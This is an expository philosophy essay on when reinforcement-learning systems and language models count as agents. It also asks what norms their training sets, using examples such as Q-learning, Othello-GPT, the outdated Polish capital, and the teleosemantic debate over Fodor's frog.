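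AlexNet seems to meet all three of Dretske's conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and AlexNet learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs because of this correlation. Labelling a panda should therefore count as an action, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It can mislabel a picture, but being able to fail doesn't make something an agent, since a heart can fail too. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

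AlexNet learned through supervised learning, in which the training data give the correct output for each input. Its answers did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback is a numerical reward, and the system's outputs affect which inputs it receives next. DQN, a system that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games at a human level in this way. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were the moves a human player could make, and its reward was the game score. The reward did not identify the right move, since a move might leave the score unchanged and still be the only way to reach the part of the game where points could be scored.

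### How credit reaches an earlier move

DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. This estimate is Q(*s*, *a*). After each move, the system updates it by the rule

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

R is the reward the system has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The bracketed term is positive when the action turned out better than the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate shifts.

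Suppose one step leads from state *s*1 to state *s*2, and a second step leads from *s*2 to a final state and brings a reward of 10. All the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first run, the first step brings no reward and the estimates at *s*2 are still 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. The second step brings the reward of 10, and its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second run, the first step again brings no reward, but the best action at *s*2 now has an estimate of 5, so the first step's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. The second step's estimate rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5.

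| Completed runs | Estimate for the first step | Estimate for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | Close to 9 | Close to 10 |

Now suppose the system can also make a move in *s*1 that gives a reward of 1 at once and ends the run. The estimate for this move can never rise above 1, so after two runs the first step on the longer path has the higher estimate. The system will then give up an immediate reward for a step that has never itself been rewarded. It learns to do this only if it sometimes explores, since a system that tried the immediate reward early and always repeated the move with the highest estimate would never find the reward of 10.

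Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, for example by giving access to later rewards. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if two conditions hold. First, a process that includes learning has made the system respond differently to different inputs, at least some of the time. Second, this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it is influenced by information about how the system's outputs affect its next input, and that its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

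Unlike a simpler appeal to reward, this account passes the error test. If the trained system takes the rival move, it gets a reward, but we can still call the move a mistake because it gives up a larger reward.

### Planners, bandits and frozen systems

Reinforcement learning systems can take account of later rewards in different ways. The R-Max algorithm learns what follows each action, then looks several steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Monte Carlo control, a cruder method, plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and comes to choose actions with high averages. It doesn't represent which state an action leads to, but that state still affects the averages. Butlin counts systems of both kinds as agents.

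He excludes planners, which work out the best course of action from a model that a programmer has supplied. For example, a route finder with a complete map may send a driver south to reach a motorway that goes north. The southward turn is instrumental, but the route finder has learned nothing.

He also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, in which the system must find out which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling one never changes the choice it faces next. This raises a problem for Dretske's bird, since a peck at a red pellet also brings its reward almost immediately. But a bird can presumably also learn to walk to the corner where the pellets are, which would make its learning sensitive to instrumental value. The sea slug's conditioned gill withdrawal is a clearer case. It meets Dretske's condition but seems to fail the new one, because the shock comes whatever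 the slug does, so the training gives it no information about the effects of its behaviour.

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and then run it with its weights fixed. For these machines, Fodor's question about when the learning period ends is easy to answer, because it ends when training stops. It is less clear whether the system is still an agent after that. If agency is the capacity to learn in the right way, the system was an agent before training began and ceased to be one when training stopped. Butlin prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs caused by the right kind of process. On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and fixing its weights does not change whether it is an agent.

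A system does not seem to stop being an agent when its learning is frozen, since a person who could learn nothing new after a brain injury would still act on what they had learned before. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Someone who shares their view might say that a frozen system contains a solution that an agent once found, but is no longer an agent.

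### A copy trained by example

Suppose we list the move a reinforcement learning system makes in every state of a game, then use the list to train a second network by supervised learning until it plays exactly as the first does. Butlin holds that the first network is an agent and the second is not. How useful a move was for gaining later rewards affected how the first network learned, but it affected the second only by affecting which moves were on the list.

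The two networks' histories set different standards for their moves, even though nobody could tell the networks apart by watching them play. Suppose the first network never found a shortcut that would have earned more points, so both networks take the long route. The first network's learning selected moves for the reward they led to, and by that standard the long route falls short. The second network learned to match the list, so the long route is correct for it and taking the shortcut would be an error.

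On Millikan's theory, the copy's moves might have the function of earning points if engineers made the copy because the original scored well. The copy's dispositions would then reproduce the original's and exist because the original's earned points, which comes close to her conditions for a proper function. Butlin could accept this and still deny that the copy has a goal, but he would then need a clear distinction between functions and goals.

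Engineers also copy trained networks directly by putting the same file of weights on many machines. It would be strange if only the machine that did the training were an agent. A defender of the instrumental view can say that copying the file preserves the weights that reward produced, whereas supervised training produces new weights by a different process. This answer is sensible, but it lets a machine inherit the history that makes it an agent. Dretske did not accept inherited history as enough for the scarlet gilia, whose colour change comes from what happened to its ancestors.

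### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

Butlin describes natural selection and learning in the same general terms. Each acts on something whose features can persist or change, whether a population of organisms or a single learning system. Its outputs affect the environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features last. When a feature lasts because it has a certain effect, producing that effect becomes its function. AlexNet's "panda" connections therefore have the function of producing the right label, just as hearts have the function of pumping.

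To acquire a goal, a system must receive feedback that includes both the reward and the next input. It must store information about how its inputs relate to later feedback and use that information to change itself, and the changes must tend to increase reward. We can then explain a move by what similar moves contribute to reward over a whole episode. This explanation applies to the whole system. DQN has the goal of a high score, but a single connection inside it has only a function, because the connection does not play a game.

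Having a goal in this sense does not require having it in mind, or showing what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, which they contrast with habit. Butlin suggests testing the proposal on living things, and says it would be some evidence for it if most animals turned out to be agents while most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms did not.

Imprinting would be a good test. It requires only exposure, so on this account a duckling's following its mother might not be an action, even if the duckling performs other actions. But on Walsh's view, the duckling would have a goal.

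Another worry is that DQN's goal belongs to the engineers, who chose both its task and its reward, the game score. An experimenter also decides what a rat must do to get food, but evolution made food rewarding to the rat. Dennett's argument about the guard robot would suggest that if this difference makes DQN's goal less real, we need to explain why a reward system chosen by engineers is worse than one produced by natural selection. A defender of self-maintenance could answer that food keeps the rat alive, while a low score does DQN no harm. Butlin sets such biological theories of agency aside because his subject is machine learning.

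### Agency without the right past

Some philosophers define agency by what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) says the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which represent what would happen if one acted in different ways. A planner that is given a map seems to have this ability, though it has learned nothing. Swampman would presumably have it too, whereas Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

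Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, emphasises internal representations and the mechanisms that keep them coherent. For example, someone who learns that a shop has closed will normally drop the plan to go there. A system could have many representations without any such mechanism, so on this view, too, an agent needs more than accurate internal states.

Butlin objects that theories based on reasoning at the time of action have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. A defender of these theories could accept this and say that DQN is not an agent either, or could reply that DQN's internal numbers estimate future reward while AlexNet's estimate which label is correct. That difference is real but hard to find in the numbers themselves. DQN's numbers count as estimates of future reward largely because training adjusted them towards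 the rewards that followed, so the second reply seems to depend on DQN's learning history.

The two approaches may not be direct competitors. Butlin's 2024 paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* assumes that there are various forms of agency, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. One form could require the right kind of learning, and another the ability to model what would happen.

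### A history the agent can use

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also make history part of agency, but they mean a history that the agent can still draw on. In their model, three factors influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

- Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual.
- Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways in which it can interact with its surroundings.
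- Its external environment is everything outside it.

The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to get food by cracking things open with a stone. It may then form the new goal of cracking open other objects it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system has goals from its designer or, loosely speaking, from nature, but that an agent can also develop its own.

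DQN would probably fail this test, since it always pursues the same score, and once it is frozen, its experiences no longer change how it plays. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents either, because training prepared them as a type of system for uses people had chosen, and their individual experiences had little influence on their goals. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier treated a model and its user as a single collaborative agent, with the user supervising.

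A simulation that Park and colleagues published in 2023 comes closer to fitting the model. Twenty-five characters live in a small virtual town, and a language model generates their actions. Each character starts with a paragraph about its occupation, personality and relationships. The software adds new observations to the character's memory and includes relevant memories in later prompts. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can argue that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation, although they sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events. Park and colleagues made no such claim, and compared the characters to animated Disney characters.

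An accessible history can be false. If someone replaced a character's memories overnight with invented ones, the character would presumably act on them just as readily. The stored record is part of the character's present state, so a local explanation can include it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want an agent's actions to be authentic, meaning they do not result from outside manipulation. To call the character's actions inauthentic because of the invented memories, they would have to consider where the memories came from, not only what the character can access.

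### Language models trained on long tasks

In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During training, such a model guesses the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts it towards the word that actually came next. As with AlexNet, the feedback gives the correct output, and the model's guess does not affect the next input. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for what they make possible later could be useful, but this kind of training has not taught the model to do so. A forum post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, similarly says that these models have no apparent incentive to develop instrumental abilities that extend beyond a single prediction.

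Butlin allowed that machines might become agents in other ways. A chatbot that could predict a user's replies and evaluate where the conversation was heading might choose its words for their later effects. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, summarises his more recent views. He treats a basic chatbot as a borderline case, whose status depends on how systematically it can learn from the text in front of it. He counts Park's characters as agents because their memory and reflection help them select useful outputs, but he doubts that they have desires.

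Companies have also long used reinforcement learning to make chatbots give answers that people prefer. In the simplest version, the model receives one reward for each answer. If each word counts as an output, early words affect later inputs, and the model can learn to choose words for their later effects. If the whole answer counts as one output, the task looks more like a bandit problem. According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin accepts that such chatbots are sensitive to instrumental value at the level of words, but notes that their training covers single prompts, not whole conversations. Such training would not directly reward a model for asking a question now in order to give a better answer later.

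Training on tasks with many steps removes much of this doubt. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a major way of training language models for interactive tasks. It cites work from 2025 on research, tool use and web browsing in which the reward depends on the whole run. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and takes an action, such as calling a search tool. It sees the result and acts again. After several turns it gives a final answer, which earns a reward of 1 or 0.

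*Self-Credit* uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and succeeds in two. The average reward is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. In its basic form, GRPO makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

This is crude, because a failed attempt can contain good steps. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on the outcome alone penalises those steps as much as the eventual mistake, and a run may include hundreds of tool calls. Over many attempts, though, a useful early search should appear more often in successes than in failures. GRPO then resembles Monte Carlo control, which also learns from total reward without representing where each action leads. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as enough for agency, so his criterion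 implies that language models trained this way are agents and have goals.

Newer methods try to credit particular steps. TRACE estimates how much each turn contributed, and *HISR* (2026) matches rewards more closely to a task's subgoals. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one that treats each complete response and the feedback it gets as a single large action. Even when actions are counted this coarsely, one action affects the next input, so the bandit objection does not apply. The survey also describes a method in which another language model judges each turn. If that model rewarded each turn only for looking sensible by itself, and training ignored later rewards, the process would be closer to a bandit problem.

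Some of what such a model does may not count as action under this criterion. Its training usually begins with text prediction, which may already have given it many useful habits. Suppose a model reads a file before editing it. It may do this only because people do so in the texts it learned from, or because reading the file first led to more successful runs. Researchers could compare how often the model does this before and after reinforcement learning. An increase would suggest that reward had shaped the habit. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because reward might have preserved a habit that would otherwise have faded, or had no effect on it.

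## What norms the training of a language model sets

Predicting text is a different task from telling the truth, and a good prediction can be a false statement. Williams (2025) gives an example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that has not been retrained since the move answers "Warsaw" when someone asks it for the capital of Poland. The answer is a good prediction of text, because it is what most people would write, but it is false.

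The local explanation of the answer is the same as it was the day before the move, when the answer was true. To decide whether the model has made a mistake by the standard of its own history, we need to know what its training selected for.

### What each stage selects for

Training usually starts with text prediction, called pre-training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text.

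Suppose a passage reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" because its author was mistaken. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 at that word (using natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The training program therefore adjusts the first model towards the false answer. Truth affects the loss only by affecting what people write. By the standard of this stage, the model errs when it fails to expect the word that was written, even if that word makes the sentence false.

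Engineers then adjust the model using feedback on its answers, often through reinforcement learning. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions are used as the reward. Other methods use ratings from an AI system, or a program that checks the final answer. Companies often ask raters to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. A rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will mark down the answer "Sydney", no matter how many people have written it.

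### Reducing error as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that reducing the loss has the same role in training as natural selection has in evolution. As in Butlin's account of learning, a feature of the network gets its function from the effect that made it last, in this case reducing the loss. They see one important difference, that mutations are random while the training program moves the weights towards a lower loss. They think this does not undermine the comparison, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

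Whether training gives a model's weights functions depends on the theory of functions. Natural selection can favour a mutation only after it has occurred in some animal, but the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the loss, without needing to try out rival models. Training need not involve the competing population that Garson's theory requires, or the copying that Millikan's requires for direct functions. Shea's theory fits better because it accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions. Millikan could also say that the weights have derived functions, which come from the purposes of the engineers who run the training.

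Even if the loss does play this part, the only function we have found so far is predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein also need the claim that representing the world can be a good way to do this. For example, a system with some grasp of physics will predict the next word of a physics textbook more accurately. Training could then favour internal states that track what a text is about, because they improve prediction.

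Research on a small network shows that training can replace memorised answers with a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them there, and that it later lost the parts it had used for memorising.

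### A model that learned Othello

The evidence Goldstein and Levinstein use most comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the model learned to give high probabilities to legal moves.

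The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

This result alone does not show that the model uses a representation of the board. Its activity might contain only a record of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from that record. The researchers therefore edited the activity that the probes had used so that it indicated a different board, and left the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, and sometimes it predicted moves that were illegal in the actual game. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model represents squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to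 move. Editing the activity to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine" again changed the predictions as expected.

The model also generalised. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games.

We can apply the error test to the edited model. Its internal state indicates a white disc where the game has a black one, and it predicts an illegal move. If training kept such states because they matched the board, this one has failed to do what such states are for. The interventions show that the model uses these states, but not why training kept them. It is plausible that training kept them because they matched the board, since matching the board makes them useful for predicting legal moves.

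It is harder to say whether the model represents anything outside the text. The list of moves determines the board, so a model that follows the list correctly cannot be wrong about the board the list describes. Suppose a clerk at a tournament writes down D3 when the player chose C4, and the written game continues legally from D3. A model that predicts the written moves well will represent the board that follows from the clerk's record, not the one on the table. Keeping track of the written game improves prediction, and keeping track of the real game helps only as far as the clerk is reliable.

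Goldstein and Levinstein similarly concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that models that do well at such tasks vary in how coherent their internal models are. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that prediction can select for hidden structure, but weaker evidence that prediction can make "Warsaw" a mistake.

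### Proximate and ultimate functions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether a model's internal states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. It starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Its replies about coconuts may make sense to the islanders, but it has never connected the word to a coconut. A language model likewise seems never to have connected its words to the things they refer to.

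"Grounding" can mean several things in this debate, such as linking words to other words or to sensory images. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, solves the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state is grounded in this way only if it carries information about something in the world and its history has given it the function of doing so. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who write about uranium have often learned about it from others who examined it, and most of us can think about uranium without ever having been near any. A language model gets information about uranium in the same indirect way, from what people have written.

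For the second condition, they distinguish two kinds of function. The model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on text. Its ultimate functions are the broader tasks it performs by producing tokens, such as answering factual questions. An ultimate function can be world-involving, meaning that performing it depends on facts about the world as well as on how words follow one another. This distinction differs from Mayr's between proximate and ultimate causes.

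Their main argument is that feedback can establish such a function. If raters reward factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. These states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and a false answer is a failure even if it is fluent. "Warsaw" therefore succeeds by the model's proximate function and fails by its ultimate one. A model that often invents facts can still have the function of getting them right, just as a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing.

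The argument assumes that the feedback depends on the facts. Raters can reward only what they believe is true, and they may also like a confident tone. But they often form their beliefs by checking, so the truth can affect the training in a way it can't when the program only compares the model's guess with a passage. Most rated answers will not be about capitals, so for any particular answer one would also have to show that feedback on other questions shaped the states that produced it.

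Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction alone. They argue that there are many more ways to describe a situation than situations to describe, so representing the situation behind a passage is often more efficient than memorising the wording. They think this can establish world-involving functions in limited domains, and their leading example is Othello-GPT. The clerk's mistake suggests that even there the function may involve the game as written rather than as played.

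Their account also implies that connecting a model to a robot does not change what the model's states represent unless success in the world has shaped those states. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so in their view the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Engineers did train RT-2 to turn images and instructions into successful movements, which can select for states that carry information about the objects the robot handles.

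Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language-model version of Swampman, an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they say its states would not be about anything. If they are right, the answer "Warsaw" is a failure for the trained model but not for the untrained one. This is as hard to believe as the claim that nothing is wrong with Swampman's heart, though perhaps less troubling, since fewer people have a firm intuition that the untrained model means something.

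### Inner structures that mirror the world

Williams considers another way a model might represent the world, through structural correspondence. In a structural correspondence, the relations among a system's internal states match the relations among other things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Researchers have found several such correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found that words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in models trained only on text.

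Such matches are too common to be enough for representation. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent asteroids. Williams therefore also asks whether the relations among the internal states affect what the system does, and whether the match helps explain why the system succeeds.

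Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first question. They studied how models answer questions about capitals, and found that at certain layers the model adds a particular list of numbers to its internal activity, which changes the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers while the model processed other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the change only made the right city more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the model uses the relation between countries and their capitals in its internal space.

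The answer to the second question depends on what counts as success. If the task is to give true answers, the model succeeded before Poland moved its capital because its internal pairing of countries and cities matched the real one, and it fails now because the two no longer match. If the task is to predict text, the model succeeds both before and after the move because its internal pairing matches what people write, and its earlier match with the real world was a side effect.

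Williams uses history to choose between these descriptions, drawing on Shea's idea that a system succeeds when it achieves the outcome that stabilised its behaviour. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a speck of dirt has failed. Similarly, pre-training stabilises a tendency to produce probable text, while feedback can select answers for what they mean. Williams concludes that a model's internal structures could represent the real world if the model uses them in a way that explains its success.

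The experiment with capitals suggests that a structure in the model affects its answers, but it doesn't show which kind of success kept that structure in place. Popular myths could help settle this, because on those subjects the most common wording differs from the truth. Researchers could look for structures that match the facts instead of the myth, and test whether feedback for accuracy strengthens them.

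### Do words bring their own norms?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training can give a model's internal states a world-involving function. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no word referred to anything would probably still become good at predicting the next word. Grindrod concludes that learning to predict words does not by itself involve the world.

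The example shows that prediction by itself is not enough to select for states that track the world, but it could still do so when the text is about the world. Natural selection also works on organisms that never meet a fly, yet frogs have fly detectors because detecting flies helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, the function of a model's state depends on why that state was useful in the model's actual history. The better reason to doubt that prediction gives states world-involving functions is that the same states would have been just as useful if people had all written the same falsehood.

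Grindrod objects that feedback is a relatively marginal procedure. Most of what makes language models impressive comes from pre-training, and models that have had no feedback already produce text that seems meaningful. It would be odd if a small adjustment at the end of training gave a model's text its meaning.

But a small change can alter a norm. Dennett's vending machine acquired a new standard of success in Panama without any change to its mechanism. The objection has also lost some force since 2024, because companies now rely much more on later training. In their 2026 summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later training has become increasingly central to what models can do. They also say that feedback can preserve states that prediction produced, because those states help the model give true answers. If so, feedback can give a state a new function without having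 built it, but only if it helps keep the state in place. A state that would have survived any training did not survive because it helped the model give true answers.

Grindrod proposes looking at the history of the words instead of the history of the model. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand has not used the sentence, because the sentence's past uses don't help explain why the ant made the marks. For Millikan, a word belongs to a lineage of copies that people keep reproducing because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements persist partly because they give hearers true beliefs. A model learns from a record of such uses, and Grindrod argues that what the words do for people helps explain why the model produces them. Its sentences can therefore continue the lineage even if its internal states represent nothing.

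Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans divides the people who use a name into producers, who can deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, and consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Language models seem to be consumers of every name they use, but consumers can still refer to things.

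On Grindrod's account, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is false after the capital has moved because of what its words mean in English, and it fails to do what statements are for. This holds whether or not the model's training selected for truth. But the standard applies to the sentence, so an outdated guidebook that contains the same sentence also fails to meet it. The account explains how a model's output can be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether anything inside the model has failed.

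Some philosophers deny even that the output is meaningful. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that an expression can have many possible meanings, that only a speaker's intentions can determine which is correct, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. Grindrod replies that something other than intentions might determine the meaning. If a model writes "bank" and the conversation continues about rivers, the later conversation could determine what the word meant. That suggestion is controversial, since we normally think a word already means something when someone uses it. But the need to choose between meanings doesn't show that the choice always requires an intention, and the sentence about Warsaw is barely ambiguous.

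### Can an optimised system respond to a norm?

Sarma argued in 2026 that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms. Even if Sarma is right, a model could still be subject to a norm, as a heart is, so "Warsaw" could be an error under a norm set by the model's history.

"Built by optimisation" describes how a system came about, but what the system can respond to seems to depend on how it works now. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an accidental twin of a trained model. Nobody optimised the twin's weights, yet it reacts to every prompt exactly as the trained model does. If the way the trained model works prevents it from responding to norms, the twin can't respond to them either, and the cause is the architecture or the weights they share, not optimisation. If responding to a norm instead requires a particular history, the trained model has a better claim to respond to norms than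 its twin does.

An objection based on history alone would also exclude people, because natural selection and reward shaped them too. Sellars's child, for example, learned to call red things red through its parents' encouragement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply similarly to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely repeat statistical patterns. They argue that human thought also involves a great deal of statistical learning, so such learning cannot rule out understanding.

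Sarma's conclusion therefore needs a premise about architecture. One possible premise is that an optimised system treats breaking any rule as a penalty that a large enough gain could outweigh. This fits a training program that combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score. But the trained model need not compute that score when it answers, just as a person raised on rewards need not calculate rewards before keeping a promise. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so any forbidden sentence is possible. This doesn't show that they lack rules, because on Sellars's view any rule must be possible to break.

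There is also some evidence that models can adjust to a standard without further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, and it supplied suitable codes for other colours. They suggest that such examples can set a temporary standard for the model's answers. Researchers could test for this by telling a model about the Polish capital's move, then asking it for the present capital and for a line from an old guidebook, which require different answers. If the model still gave the right answer to each when they reworded the instructions, it would be hard to deny that it can respond to norms in some sense. It might still be only conforming to a standard, rather than obeying it in Sellars's sense.

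## When one history fits several norms

The outdated answer "Warsaw" is false, but it meets the standard of predicting text. It is hard to say whether a model's training set that standard or the standard of truth, because most of what people write about capitals is true, so an answer that met one standard usually met the other. Philosophers have argued about this kind of case since the 1980s, usually with a frog as the example.

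A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues (1959) recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve and found fibres that respond best to a small dark object moving across its view. They noted that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. Where the frog's ancestors lived, most small dark moving things were flies or other insects, which are food. So the target of a typical successful snap was a fly, food and a small dark moving thing all at once.

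Suppose an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past the frog, and the frog swallows it. Something has gone wrong if the frog's signal is supposed to go with food, but not if it is supposed to go with small dark moving things. Like the answers of Wittgenstein's pupil, the frog's history fits more than one rule. But here it is harder to dismiss one of the rules as irrelevant, because it helped the frog's ancestors that their prey was dark and moving, and also that it was food.

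### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor used the frog in *A Theory of Content* (1990) to argue that natural selection cannot tell us what an animal's inner states are about. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the environment where frogs evolved, the flies within reach and the small dark moving things within reach were the same objects.
2. A frog that snapped at flies would therefore have caught just as many as a frog that snapped at small dark moving things.
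3. Selection can favour one tendency over another only if they lead to different numbers of descendants.
4. So selection did not favour snapping at flies over snapping at small dark moving things, or the other way round.

What a signal is about depends on the description. "There is a fly" is false of a pellet, but "there is a small dark moving thing" is true of it. Fodor wrote of flies that selection is not affected by "what description you eat them under". He and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later extended the argument to evolutionary biology as a whole in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Most reviewers in biology and philosophy rejected the book.

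The usual reply comes from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984), which describes a child's toy. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of discs with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them are green. They get through because they are small, and painting a large ball green would not help it. Sober says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness. The third step of Fodor's argument overlooks this difference, since two properties can always occur together even when only one of them produced the result.

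This reply is enough for the toy, where colour did nothing. In the frog's case, it rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. Being dark and moving made the nerve fibres fire, and being nutritious made the snap worth the effort. Both properties helped the frog's ancestors survive, at different points in the process. We still need a reason to let one of those points determine what the signal is about.

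### Two verdicts on the pellet

*Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, explains that Millikan thinks a representation's content depends on how an organism uses it, not on how the organism produces it. The frog's tongue and stomach use the signal, and when they succeeded in feeding the frog's ancestors, they did so because there was food where the signal led them to strike. The signal therefore means something like "food there", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

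This approach has the advantage of allowing for signals that are usually wrong. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger, but beavers are cautious and often slap when there is none. The slap is still about danger, because diving in response benefits other beavers only when there is danger. Similarly, for Millikan the bacterium's magnetic needle represents the direction away from oxygen, because the bacterium needs to get away from oxygen and has no use for north. A theory based on causes would seem to imply that the needle represents north, since only the magnetic field turns it.

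Critics say that this makes the content depend on things the animal cannot detect. Paul Pietroski (1992) imagined creatures called kimus. A mutation gives them an inner state that red things trigger, and they like being in that state. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and they survive because this happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that the state is about the absence of snorfs. But a kimu would not recognise a snorf if it met one, and it is more natural to say that the kimu sees something red. Millikan's defenders can accept the odd result, since they never claimed that a creature could recognise whatever its states are about.

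In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. A response needs a cause, and the nerve cells of ancestral frogs fired because something was small, dark and moving. Its being nutritious did not cause them to fire, because a frog cannot detect nutrition from a distance. The signal therefore represents a small dark moving thing, and it is correct when a pellet rolls past.

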